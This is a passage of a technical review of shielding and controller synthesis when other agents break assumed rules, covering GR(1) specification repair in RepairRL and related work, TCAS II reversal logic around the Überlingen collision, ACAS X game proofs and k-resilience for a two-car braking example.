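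In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command, the new method never crashed during 1,000 training episodes, while Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times. The new method also earned more reward. The guarantee holds only if one of the initial models is correct.

This method wouldn't help much with the leader's braking limit. Suppose the shield starts with models that limit braking to 8, 10 and 12 m/s². It allows only actions that are safe under all three, so it is as cautious as if it had only the 12 m/s² model. The shield can rule out a lower limit when the leader brakes harder than that limit allows, but it can't rule out the highest one, however often the leader brakes gently. Using several models helps more when they predict clearly different motions, such as an obstacle standing still or moving in a circle.

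Later work from the same line of research drops the free choice. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) replaces every rejected action with a randomly chosen safe one. It assumes that the model of the environment is correct, so its shield has no response when the model is wrong.

Free choice is still useful in simulated training, where crashes do no harm. By practising behind lead cars that brake at 12 or 15 m/s², a learner may find manoeuvres that make a collision less severe when no wider limit leaves the car in a winning region.

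## Repairing a broken rule in a logical specification

Software can raise the braking limit it assumes for the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s², but a rule such as "cars wait at a red light" has no number to adjust. When a driver breaks such a rule, the software can delete it for that driver, as Koschi and Althoff's software usually does, or look for a weaker rule that allows what the driver did. Either change means the controller must handle more possible behavior from other agents, so it may no longer have a winning strategy. If the shield is built from a logical specification that states each assumption and guarantee as a separate formula, a program can search for a repair and test whether the controller still has a winning strategy.

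### GR(1) specifications

Most work on such repairs uses GR(1) specifications (short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1"). They describe the world with variables that are either true or false. The environment sets some of them, such as "a car is waiting", and the controller sets the others. The specification has the form

(θₑ ∧ □ρₑ ∧ □◇J₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ □ρₛ ∧ □◇K₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Kₙ)

with the assumptions about the environment on the left and the controller's guarantees on the right. On each side, θ describes the permitted starting states and ρ the permitted steps. The sign □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇J means that J becomes true again and again. The ρ parts are safety conditions, and the J and K parts are liveness conditions.

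Synthesis tools usually interpret the implication strictly. The controller must obey ρₛ for as long as the environment has obeyed ρₑ, so it can't break a guarantee now and rely on the environment to break an assumption later.

For temporal logic in general, the time needed to compute a controller can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. For GR(1) specifications, it grows only polynomially with the number of states, but each additional variable doubles that number.

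A program called a synthesiser computes the winning region, and the shield blocks any action that breaks ρₛ or leaves the region. This keeps all the recurring goals achievable, but the shield doesn't make the learner pursue them.

### The mine pump

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* presents RepairRL, a shield that repairs its own specification. Its main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. The environment sets "high water" and "methane", and the controller sets "pump". The specification has four rules:

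- Guarantee 1: after high water, the pump runs at the next step.
- Guarantee 2: after methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- Assumption 1: after two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- Assumption 2: high water and methane never occur together.

Suppose that high water and methane do occur together. RepairRL then goes through these steps:

1. A monitor reports that assumption 2 has failed, and the system pauses the learner.
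2. A rule-learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the recorded events. Here it can simply delete assumption 2.
3. The synthesiser tests whether the controller still has a winning strategy. It has none, because after high water and methane together the pump would have to be both on and off.
4. The synthesiser produces a counter-strategy, which is a plan by which the environment can force the controller to fail. The learning program uses it to find weaker guarantees, and repeats this until a winning strategy exists.
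5. The synthesiser computes a new winning region and a new shield.

The repaired guarantee 1 is □(high water ∧ ¬methane → next pump), so the pump no longer has to run when there is methane. Weakening guarantee 2 instead would also make the game winnable. RepairRL's developers chose guarantee 1 because they considered an explosion worse than a flood, a preference the formulas don't express.

The repaired specification allows the mine to flood if the methane never clears. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, the developers had to add the assumption that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. This is a liveness assumption, so the monitor can only warn when a long time has passed without a two-step gap in the methane.

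### Results in two simulations

High water and methane never occurred together in training but could in the evaluation, where an episode counted as a success if it satisfied guarantee 2 and the repaired guarantee 1. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Rewards are negative because they consist of penalties for pumping and for high water.

| Controller | Reward in evaluation | Successful episodes |
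|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed strategy from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with RepairRL | −765 | 100% |

RepairRL achieved full compliance with little loss of reward. But the original shield allowed any action whenever the two guarantees conflicted, and the learner broke the methane rule in every episode. Making "pump off" the default for conflicts would probably have achieved the same compliance without any repair.

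The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for air. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the evaluation, it used two units per step once its supply had fallen to 48 of 64 units. With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode. With RepairRL it never did, though the average reward fell from 225 in training to 59. A shield computed in advance from the repaired specification was equally safe and earned 76. With only five training runs each, the difference between 59 and 76 may be chance.

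RepairRL kept the oxygen guarantee and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. Those goals conflict with the guarantee. At two units per step, a full oxygen supply lasts 32 steps, but a round trip takes 34 steps to the third level and 46 to the fourth.

This repair was easy because the designers' specification already contained a variable for the faster rate and a rule for its effect. RepairRL only had to delete a rule stating that the faster rate would not begin at that oxygen level. This kind of repair can't describe behavior for which the specification has no variable, such as another driver straddling two lanes.

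### The soundness theorem and the present state

RepairRL's soundness theorem starts from a specification with a winning strategy and a recorded violation of its assumptions. It states that the repaired specification has four properties:

- The new assumptions allow the recorded events.
- The controller has a winning strategy.
- The new assumptions allow everything that the old ones allowed.
- The new guarantees allow everything that the old ones allowed.

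The new guarantees hold only while the environment satisfies the new assumptions. RepairRL adds a corollary that the current state is in the new winning region, so the system can continue safely from there.

The corollary does not follow in general. A winning strategy has to exist from the permitted starting states, but it may not exist from the present state, which the system reached under the old shield. That shield may have allowed moves that the new one would block. In Seaquest, surfacing from the greatest depth takes 23 steps and 23 units of oxygen, so the original shield would let the submarine be there with 40 units. If oxygen use then doubled, the submarine would need 46 units and run out on the way up. In the experiment, the rate doubled when the submarine had 48 units, just enough to surface from any depth. The follower in the two-car example had the same problem as the submarine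 with 40 units, because the leader's new limit left the follower's gap 5 m too short.

A designer can fix this problem by checking whether a strategy exists from the robot's present state. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) make that state the only permitted starting state before they look for a new strategy, so any strategy the synthesiser finds works from where the robot is.

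### Choosing between repairs

Several repairs may satisfy the theorem, and some lose more than others. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared data bus. Its guarantees are that every request eventually leads to a grant, that neither device gets access while the bus is inactive, and that the two never have access at once. The only assumption is that the bus is always active.

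Suppose the bus is inactive for one step. If the repair deletes the assumption, the bus could stay inactive forever, and the arbiter could not grant requests without breaking the rule against accessing an inactive bus. An earlier repair method therefore deleted that rule too. The resulting arbiter ignores whether the bus is active.

A better repair changes "always active" (□a) to "active again eventually" (□◇a). The arbiter can then hold each request until the bus is active, and all the guarantees remain. However, a monitor can no longer detect a violation of the assumption.

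This kind of repair works because the arbiter only has to grant requests eventually. It would not protect a car at a junction, since a driver who eventually gives way may cause a collision first.

Georgescu and colleagues propose criteria for choosing between repairs. They call a formula stronger if it allows fewer behaviours.

- If the assumptions are equivalent, prefer the repair with stronger guarantees.
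- If the guarantees are equivalent, prefer the repair with stronger assumptions.
- If one repair has both stronger assumptions and stronger guarantees, prefer it.
- If each repair keeps a guarantee that the other loses, keep both and let a person choose.

The last case covers the choice between flood and explosion. If the variables were named a, b and c, there would be no reason in the formulas to prefer one repair over the other.

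The preference for stronger assumptions is unusual, because designers normally want a controller that works under the weakest assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one violation gives little information about the environment. If the software loosens an assumption too much in one direction, a later violation may force it to loosen the assumption in another direction as well, and the controller may then have to give up a guarantee that a more careful repair would have kept.

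Preferring the strongest assumption that fits the evidence is seriously risky for a collision shield, because that assumption is also the least cautious. In the two-car example, it would leave no buffer above the leader's measured braking, so the follower might soon have to detect another violation, again after a delay. This second violation could cause a crash, whereas a bus arbiter can tolerate repeated violations.

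### Five case studies

Georgescu and colleagues compared their learning method with a simpler one that deletes the violated assumptions and then deletes as few guarantees as possible. By their criteria, the learned repair was better in all five cases.

| Case | Does deletion lose guarantees? | Specifications the learning method examined |
|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | Yes | 831 |
| Lift | No | 21 |
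| Mine pump | Yes | 4,571 |
| Traffic light, one road | Yes | 12 |
| Traffic light, two roads | No | 21 |

They report that the learned repairs kept all the original guarantees, but the repair they print for the mine pump weakens one of them, the methane rule. After methane, the pump may now run if high water and methane occur together at the next step. The repair keeps the pumping rule and replaces the broken assumption with a new one, that high water and methane never occur together *while the pump is running*.

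Under these rules, every winning strategy starts the pump when water and methane are both present. The controller receives both readings before it sets the pump at each step. If it leaves the pump off and both hazards clear at the next step, the pumping rule requires the pump to run and the methane rule requires it to be off. Switching the pump on makes the new assumption false, which releases the controller from its guarantees. Selvaraj and colleagues' exploiting controller also depended on an assumption that its own actions could make false.

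The recorded violation ends with both hazards present and the pump off, which is already a losing state under the repaired specification. The formal definition of a repair allows this because it requires a winning strategy only from the permitted starting states. A designer should therefore reject any repair that adds the controller's own variables to an assumption, unless a further check shows that the controller can't exploit it.

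### One violation as evidence for a new rule

In the case with traffic lights on two roads, a program can learn about drivers from a single event. The original specification assumed that a car waiting at a red light is still there at the next step. In the recorded violation, a car on each road drove away while its light was red during an emergency, which was over at the next step.

The learned assumptions let car A leave on red only if, among other conditions, car B is also waiting and leaves too, and there is an emergency that ends at that step. The emergency may well have been why car A left, and car B may have been a coincidence, but one event isn't enough to tell. A driver who later runs a red light alone would break the new rule too.

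In the one-road case, a car failed to move off on green while police were present. The learned rule is still that cars move off at once on green, except when police are present. This exception seems sensible only because people know how drivers behave around police. The program had no more evidence for it than for the rule about car B.

Meng and Kress-Gazit's method generalises even less. It adds to the assumption only the exact change it observed, including the complete state before and after the change and the robot's action at the time. If the same obstacle moves again in slightly different circumstances, the robot needs another repair.

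A single violation proves that a rule about another driver is false, but it doesn't show when that driver will break it again. Deleting the rule for that driver is therefore a safer way to avoid collisions than replacing it with a narrow exception. If the car can't drive acceptably without the rule, a person should decide in advance which guarantee to give up.

The violation may also be a false alarm, as most were in Koschi and Althoff's drives near Munich. RepairRL's repairs only ever weaken the assumptions, so if every false alarm triggered a repair, the specification would gradually lose rules that nobody had broken.

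### How long a repair takes

Meng and Kress-Gazit tested their method on a mobile robot that carried a cup between tables. When someone moved a stone, violating the specification's assumption that the stone was fixed, the robot abandoned its current action. The software took 0.4 s to relax the assumption, 16 s to find a repair and 1.1 s to compute a new strategy. The repair gave the robot a new skill, placing a block where the stone had been, and left its guarantees unchanged.

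At 20 m/s, a car travels 350 m in those 17.5 s. The follower in the two-car example had 1.54 s to respond.

Larger specifications take much longer to repair. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou et al., 2025) uses a language model to propose new skills and a GR(1) synthesiser to check them, so a bad proposal can't pass. With 37 variables, this took 92 s on average, compared with 144 s for the purely formal method. With 64 to 79 variables, the formal method never finished within its 3,000 s limit. In one case run without the limit, it ran out of memory after more than five hours. The language model found a valid repair in 35 of 36 runs across all sizes.

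Meng and colleagues used a model from September 2024, and newer models may well propose repairs faster. But the formal work also takes time. Computing the original strategy alone took 90 s for a factory with 71 environment variables.

A simulation is easy to pause during the repair, and a slow robot can stand still. A car at 20 m/s has to brake first, and stopping where it is may be unsafe. The car therefore needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the broken rule, and the repair can begin only once the car is in a state that stays safe.

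Georgescu and colleagues consider their search too slow to run during operation and recommend computing repairs in advance for violations that designers can foresee. The Seaquest shield computed beforehand suggests this can work well. Koschi and Althoff's eleven constraints would require eleven prepared specifications if only one constraint could fail at a time, but 2,048 to cover every combination of failures for a single road user.

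## Reversing a manoeuvre when the other aircraft does not comply

Airliners already carry a system designed to respond to one foreseeable violation of its assumptions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radios that report identity and altitude. It gives the pilot a vertical instruction, called a resolution advisory, typically 25 to 30 seconds before two aircraft would pass closest to each other. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate so that one pilot hears "climb" and the other "descend".

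TCAS II is not a shield in the strict sense because it only advises pilots, and it relies on the pilots of both aircraft to obey. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar reported in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006) that most pilots in recordings from the Boston area had failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage had moved in the wrong direction.

### Yaizu and Überlingen

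Early versions of TCAS II kept a coordinated pair of advisories until the aircraft had passed each other. Version 7.0, which Europe required from 2000, can reverse them, so that the pilot first told to descend is then told to climb, and the other pilot is told to descend. Its designers added this mainly for encounters in which one pilot does not obey. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing by Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, names two accidents to which flaws in the reversal logic contributed.

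The first was a near-collision at Yaizu, Japan, in January 2001. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, lists it as one case of a recurring pattern. Two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, a controller gives one of them a late instruction that contradicts its advisory, and the pilot follows the controller. Both aircraft then climb, or both descend.

The second was the collision of a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had version 7.0 and had been flying level at about 36,000 feet on converging courses.

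| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew receives a climb advisory and the Boeing's crew a descend advisory |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew receives an advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
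| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew receives an advisory to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A reversal would have had the Boeing climb while the Tupolev continued to descend, but neither aircraft's TCAS issued one in the 36 seconds between the first advisories and the collision.

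### Why version 7.0 did not reverse

When both aircraft have TCAS II, version 7.0 allows an aircraft to switch from "descend" to "climb" only if it is at least 100 feet (30 m) above the other. Two aircraft that descend together from the same altitude may stay within 100 feet of each other until they meet. In one of Chabert's simulations, the condition became true two seconds after the closest approach.

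A reversal also needs time to take effect. The standard pilot model assumes that the pilot reacts to a reversal after 2.5 seconds and then changes vertical speed at 0.35 g, about a third of the acceleration of gravity. If both aircraft are descending at 1,500 feet a minute (7.6 m/s) and one is told to climb at the same rate instead, they gain 100 feet of vertical separation about 6.7 seconds after the reversal. In July 2001, a crew over Belgium descended against a climb advisory, and the two aircraft passed with 108 feet of vertical separation. When Chabert simulated version 7.0 on the radar data, the reversal came one second before the closest approach, far too late to help.

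Another obstacle is that each unit assumes its own pilot will obey. If a pilot descends against a climb advisory, the software on board still predicts the separation that a climb would produce, so the existing advisory appears sufficient and the software keeps it.

Only one aircraft of the pair can start a reversal. Every transponder has a fixed address, and the aircraft with the lower address is the master. The other can only follow the master's decision.

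European analysts identified the weakness in early 2000, before either accident, and proposed a correction called CP112 that year. CP112 relaxed the 100-foot rule and made each unit check whether its own pilot was manoeuvring against the advisory. But if the disobeying pilot was not in the master aircraft, the unit that detected the problem could not start a reversal, and the master's unit detected no problem because its own pilot was complying. CP112 could therefore help in only about half of these encounters. Removing the priority rule might have caused conflicts with older versions still in use, so an enhanced proposal, CP112E, gave the master a second way to detect the problem.

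### What version 7.1 checks

Version 7.1 includes CP112E. In the design that Chabert describes, a reversal of this kind is possible only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. The wait can grow to 15 seconds if the aircraft needs longer to reach the advised vertical speed. Both aircraft must also be climbing, or both descending, at more than 1,000 feet a minute. The software then applies two tests:

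- **Predicted distance.** The software projects both vertical speeds forward to the closest approach, allowing for tracking error. If the pilot has a descend advisory, the test is positive when the aircraft might end up less than 120 feet below the other one, or above it. This must happen in two of the last three calculation cycles.
- **Disobedience on board.** If the pilot has a climb advisory but is descending at more than 1,200 feet a minute, the software stops assuming that he will obey. It projects his actual vertical speed instead, and reverses if this would bring the aircraft within 120 feet of each other.

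The master can start a reversal through the first test if its pilot is obedient, or through the second if he is not. Both advisories change in either case. The disobedient pilot's new advisory matches what he is already doing, but the obedient pilot has to reverse his manoeuvre, and EUROCONTROL expects him to respond within 2.5 seconds.

In the encounter where version 7.0 reversed two seconds too late, CP112E reversed 22 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft passed more than 1,200 feet apart. At Überlingen, the time limits would have allowed a reversal between about 21:35:06 and 21:35:28. Chabert concludes that either proposal could have made a reversal possible there.

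An aircraft without TCAS, or with TCAS set to give only traffic warnings, has no advisory to follow, so version 7.1 uses only the predicted distance. Version 7.0 could also reverse in these encounters, but usually not when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other. Chabert found no operational reason for this limit and attributes it to an oversight in an earlier change. *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), reports that up to seven failed reversals a year were found with version 7.0, counting both kinds of encounter.

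Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording confused pilots, and IFALPA reports up to 23 incorrect responses a year. Disobedience was also hard to detect, because some of the old advisories allowed a pilot to keep descending at up to 2,000 feet a minute. In *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, Chludzinski (2009) found that the new advisory resolved 40 simulated encounters with an unresponsive pilot and caused four new near-collisions. In most of the resolved encounters, the software could detect sooner that the pilot was not responding. Designers of other systems could also choose instructions that make disobedience easy to observe.

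### The MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory evaluations

Collisions are too rare to count, so evaluators count near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the chance of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. Zeitlin and colleagues report evaluations by MITRE, the research organisation that developed the advisory logic, by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and by a European team. The table gives risk ratios for encounters between two equipped aircraft in which one pilot ignores his advisories.

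| Evaluator and traffic model | Encounters per run | Version 7.0 | With CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, United States | 1,086,000 | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Lincoln, Europe | 1,000,000 | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Lincoln, international standard | 1,140,000 | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The absolute values depend heavily on the simulation. For version 7.0, the European team obtained 11.0% with the international standard model, whereas Lincoln obtained 42.2%. But all three groups found that CP112E reduced the risk, by between 12% and 36%. Getting pilots to obey would reduce the risk much more, since MITRE's ratio was only 2.3% when both pilots obeyed.

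Lincoln also simulated 250,000 encounters of the Überlingen type, in which CP112E cut near-collisions by 46%. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach. The software waits 10 seconds and makes no reversals in the last 4, so it has between 1 and 6 seconds to act. If the pilot who obeyed the advisory responded slowly, the overall reduction fell to about 10%.

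Zeitlin and colleagues estimate that without the change, such encounters would cause one collision in Europe every four years. They based this on two incidents at one airline over 14 months, so the actual rate of encounters could be about eight times lower or nearly four times higher than the one they used.

### Encounters that reversals made worse

Chludzinski examined version 7.1 in a stress test of about 8.4 million encounters, with manoeuvres timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS.

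| Encounter | Near-collisions removed by version 7.1 | New near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, one pilot does not respond | 648 | 40 |
| One aircraft without TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft equipped, both pilots obey | 0 | 23 |

The test deliberately includes extreme cases, so these counts are not rates for real traffic. The test also leaves out pilots who react to an advisory by doing the opposite. A simulated pilot who does not respond continues on his planned path.

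In most of the 23 encounters in the last row, one aircraft was initially climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute and received an advisory in the opposite direction. A pilot who obeys in the standard way reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. If the aircraft was climbing, it is still climbing at more than 1,000 feet a minute 13 seconds after the advisory to descend. The other aircraft can start checking for compliance after 10 seconds, when an obedient pilot who needs more time looks the same as one who is ignoring TCAS. Delay in the tracking prolongs the confusion. Chludzinski did not consider these cases alarming, because they combine extreme vertical speeds with an uncommon set of equipment.

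The designers also tried shortening the wait from 10–15 seconds to 8–10 seconds, because CP112E performed relatively poorly at low altitude. The shorter wait helped in some encounters but caused problems in significantly more, so they dropped it.

The designers also dropped a part of CP112E that was meant to block harmful reversals when both pilots obey. In one of Chabert's simulations, an aircraft was levelling off when its pilot received an advisory to keep climbing. Before he could comply, version 7.0 reversed the advisory, and the two aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other. Without the reversal, they would have been more than 400 feet apart. The correction solved this case, but Lincoln found that it reduced separation in other encounters where both pilots obeyed. Nobody had observed the problem outside simulations, so the designers chose not to delay the rest of the change for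 it.

Whether the upgrade is worthwhile therefore depends on how often pilots disobey. Lincoln compared the risk of near-collisions that only CP112E would prevent with the risk of those that only version 7.0 would prevent. Version 7.0 was safer only if pilots obeyed more than about 99% of advisories, which is unrealistic given the recordings from Boston. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) reached the same conclusion with a newer model of American traffic. The European Union required version 7.1 in new aircraft from March 2012 and in existing ones by December 2015.

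### Proofs for ACAS X

ACAS X is the American successor to TCAS II. It chooses advisories using a precomputed table of scores, which penalises near-collisions heavily and unnecessary advisories lightly. The table is too large to verify directly, with at least half a trillion cases to check. Researchers instead prove which advisories are safe in which situations, and can then compare the table's choices with those results.

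Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes this assumption by modelling the encounter as a hybrid game, and verifies seven models in KeYmaera X.

| Model | What the intruder may do | How long the advisory must be safe |
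|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly straight | Indefinitely |
| 2 | Change its vertical speed | Indefinitely |
| 3 | Change the horizontal closing speed | Indefinitely |
| 4 | Fly straight | For a limited time |
| 5 | Change its vertical speed | For a limited time |
| 6 | Fly straight | Until a further advisory that is safe indefinitely |
| 7 | Change its vertical speed | Until a further advisory that is safe indefinitely |

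In model 2, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a limit c. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the protected aircraft has to allow for the worst case. If the advisory requires relative acceleration a, the winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at its limit, the two aircraft separate as fast as the advisory required.

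This strategy never needs a reversal, but it requires more than the standard pilot response. When a and c are both 0.25 g, the pilot has to accelerate at 0.5 g. A pilot who accelerates at only 0.25 g gains no vertical speed relative to an intruder that accelerates equally in the same direction. The pilot also has to keep accelerating at c after reaching the advised speed, which at 0.25 g adds almost 10,000 feet per minute to the aircraft's vertical speed in 20 seconds. Models 4 to 7 add an upper limit on relative vertical speed.

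Models 6 and 7 come closer to how pilots use the system, because they allow a mild first advisory if a later one can still guarantee safety. The later advisory can strengthen the first or reverse it. To prove that a reversal will work, Cleaveland and colleagues need to know the lowest and highest points the protected aircraft could have reached by then.

Model 5 has the protected aircraft estimate the intruder's acceleration limit. If the intruder is about to exceed the estimate, the game lets the protected aircraft revise it and choose a new acceleration before the motion continues. A real monitor would need time to detect the excess, while the intruder kept moving. Cleaveland and colleagues' proofs for models 5 and 7 avoid this problem by setting the estimate to the worst case from the start.

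All seven proofs still assume that the protected aircraft's pilot carries out the winning strategy. Where the intruder can change its vertical speed, the protected aircraft must be able to accelerate faster than the intruder. No model lets the intruder manoeuvre vertically and horizontally at once, and in model 3 it cannot turn around to chase the protected aircraft.

Cleaveland and colleagues' description of ACAS X doesn't mention a separate check for compliance, though the system in service may have one. Even without a check, the table may still respond when an intruder moves the wrong way, because its scores depend on the current state of the encounter and so change with the intruder's movement, whatever the pilot's reasons.

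One of Feng and colleagues' tests of their adaptive shield is an encounter with compliant and non-compliant intruders. Such a shield has to allow for a non-compliant intruder from the start, because its limits can only narrow. As with a driver's braking, past compliance doesn't guarantee that the pilot will keep complying.

### Choosing between opposite manoeuvres

When the car ahead brakes too hard, braking reduces the risk of hitting it whatever its driver does next, but aircraft have no equivalent manoeuvre. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, both descending at 1,500 feet a minute, 15 seconds before their closest approach. The protected aircraft has a descend advisory and the intruder should be climbing. The table gives their vertical separation at the closest approach if the protected aircraft's pilot takes 2.5 seconds to respond to a new advisory and the intruder acts at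 once. Both aircraft accelerate at 0.25 g, except that the protected aircraft accelerates at 0.35 g when it reverses.

| Protected aircraft | Intruder keeps descending | Intruder levels off | Intruder starts to climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps descending | 0 feet | 336 feet | 595 feet |
| Levels off | 274 feet | 63 feet | 321 feet |
| Climbs | 514 feet | 178 feet | 81 feet |

Every row contains a separation below 100 feet, so every choice the protected aircraft has fails against at least one of the intruder's choices. Persisting is best if the intruder is about to obey and worst if it is not. Levelling off, the closest an aircraft can come to stopping, fails if the intruder also levels off. At this moment the software has detected only that the intruder is still descending, which is consistent with all three columns.

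Waiting to see which column applies leaves less time for a reversal to work. If the intruder keeps descending, a reversal 15 seconds before the closest approach produces 514 feet of separation, but one at 7 seconds produces only 114 feet. A designer can avoid having to choose between manoeuvres by giving the protected aircraft enough acceleration to escape in one direction whatever the intruder does, as Cleaveland and colleagues' proofs require. Otherwise the fallback has to include both manoeuvres and a test for choosing between them.

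## Which guarantees survive a violation

After another agent breaks an assumption, braking harder, widening a limit or reversing a climb can help, but each preserves a different guarantee. Which guarantee survives depends on how the designer wrote the original one and how much room the system has left.

Once an assumption has failed, any behaviour satisfies a guarantee of the form "the assumptions imply the guarantees". The controller may still behave sensibly but, as Georgescu and colleagues point out, nothing ensures that it keeps the guarantees that matter for safety. They also warn that designers may choose assumptions to make the game winnable rather than to describe the world accurately. Assumptions chosen this way are likely to be violated.

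### Four aims and their pay-offs

Bloem and colleagues set four aims for a controller:

- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees as long as the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: keep whatever guarantees the situation still allows after an assumption has failed.
- Never give up: when no strategy is certain to succeed, choose one that succeeds if the environment behaves better than the worst case.
- Cooperate: let the environment fulfil its assumptions, or help it to, instead of making it fail.

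They compare methods by the pay-off each one gives to the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

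In the standard column, a crash after a violation scores the same as a journey without incident. The error-resilient column gives the controller a reason to avoid the crash. In both columns, though, a controller that can't fulfil its guarantees can raise its score from 0 to 1 by making the assumptions fail too. Only the cooperative column ranks the failure of both assumptions and guarantees last.

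The third aim matters for a car that has already left its winning region. The follower that was 5 m too close after its leader's limit widened was still right to brake, although no action could guarantee its escape. For such cases, Bloem and colleagues describe admissible strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

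None of the eleven approaches they compared in 2014 met all four aims.

### The strict reading and its gap

The strict reading of GR(1) specifications holds the controller to its safety guarantees until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out some strategies in which the controller wins by forcing the environment to break an assumption. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must keep making requests but may not repeat a request before it receives a grant, and the controller must grant each request at the next step. If the controller never grants anything, the environment breaks an assumption whether it repeats its request or stops making requests. The controller then wins under the plain implication but loses under the strict reading, because it broke its own guarantee first.

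If the system only has to grant each request eventually, the trick works again. There is no violation under the strict reading, because the system has not broken its guarantee at any single moment.

Designers can swap the players' roles and check whether the environment can fulfil its assumptions whatever the system does. "The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" passes this test because no follower can make it false, while "The leader is never closer than the follower's stopping distance" fails because a follower can. The test is stricter than necessary, so an assumption that fails it may still be harmless.

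The strict reading gives no protection after the first violation. For that, the designer has to plan for violations in advance.

### k-resilience

*Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) introduced k-resilience for systems such as aircraft computers. A k-resilient system can withstand up to k faults in close succession, recover, and repeat this indefinitely.

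They illustrate resilience with four states in a row. Each fault moves the system one state to the right, each recovery step moves it one to the left, and state 4 is an error state it can't leave. From state 1, two faults in quick succession lead to state 3, and two fault-free steps lead back to state 1. Three faults in a row lead to state 4. State 1 is therefore 2-resilient.

If faults are rare, a limit on faults in close succession is much less likely to be exceeded than a limit on total faults. Huang and colleagues consider a 20-hour flight with a fault every 10 hours on average and repairs that take 36 seconds. If the aircraft can withstand only one fault in the whole flight, the chance of exceeding that limit is 59.4%. If it can withstand one fault per repair period, the chance is 0.2%. With a limit of three faults instead of one, the chances are 14.3% and about two in a billion.

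For GR(1) specifications, violations of the safety assumptions take the place of faults. *DCSYNTH* (2017) adds a number b that defines recovery. The count of violations resets after b or more consecutive steps without a violation.

In the two-car example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the shield decides every half-second. Each half-second in which the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², above the assumed maximum of 8 m/s², counts as one violation. The table gives the gap the follower needs to hold its speed until the next decision and still stop safely by braking at 6 m/s².

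| Violations tolerated before recovery | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 m |
| 1 | 20.0 m |
| 2 | 21.2 m |
| 3 | 22.0 m |
| 4 or more | 22.3 m |

The leader stops after 2.1 s of such braking, so a gap of 22.3 m covers any number of violations during one stop.

Suppose the gap is 20.0 m and the leader commits one violation, which uses up all the follower's spare distance. If the leader then cruises, the follower regains its margin after 0.6 s of braking. If the leader keeps braking at the permitted 8 m/s², the margin doesn't return until the leader stops, 1.9 s later, so b has to be four half-second steps. A second violation after only one clean step would end in a collision at 3.2 m/s.

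For this follower, k-resilience to one violation instead of any number shortens the gap by only 2.3 m. The flight figures also depend on faults occurring independently, but a driver who brakes too hard in one half-second will probably do so in the next.

The size of a violation matters as much as the number. If the car ahead brakes at 15 m/s² for just half a second, the follower loses 7.1 m of room, more than if the car ahead brakes to a complete stop at 9.5 m/s². In Huang and colleagues' model, the designer lists every possible fault in advance, which limits the size of a violation. A designer who counts violations by other drivers has to set a size limit separately.

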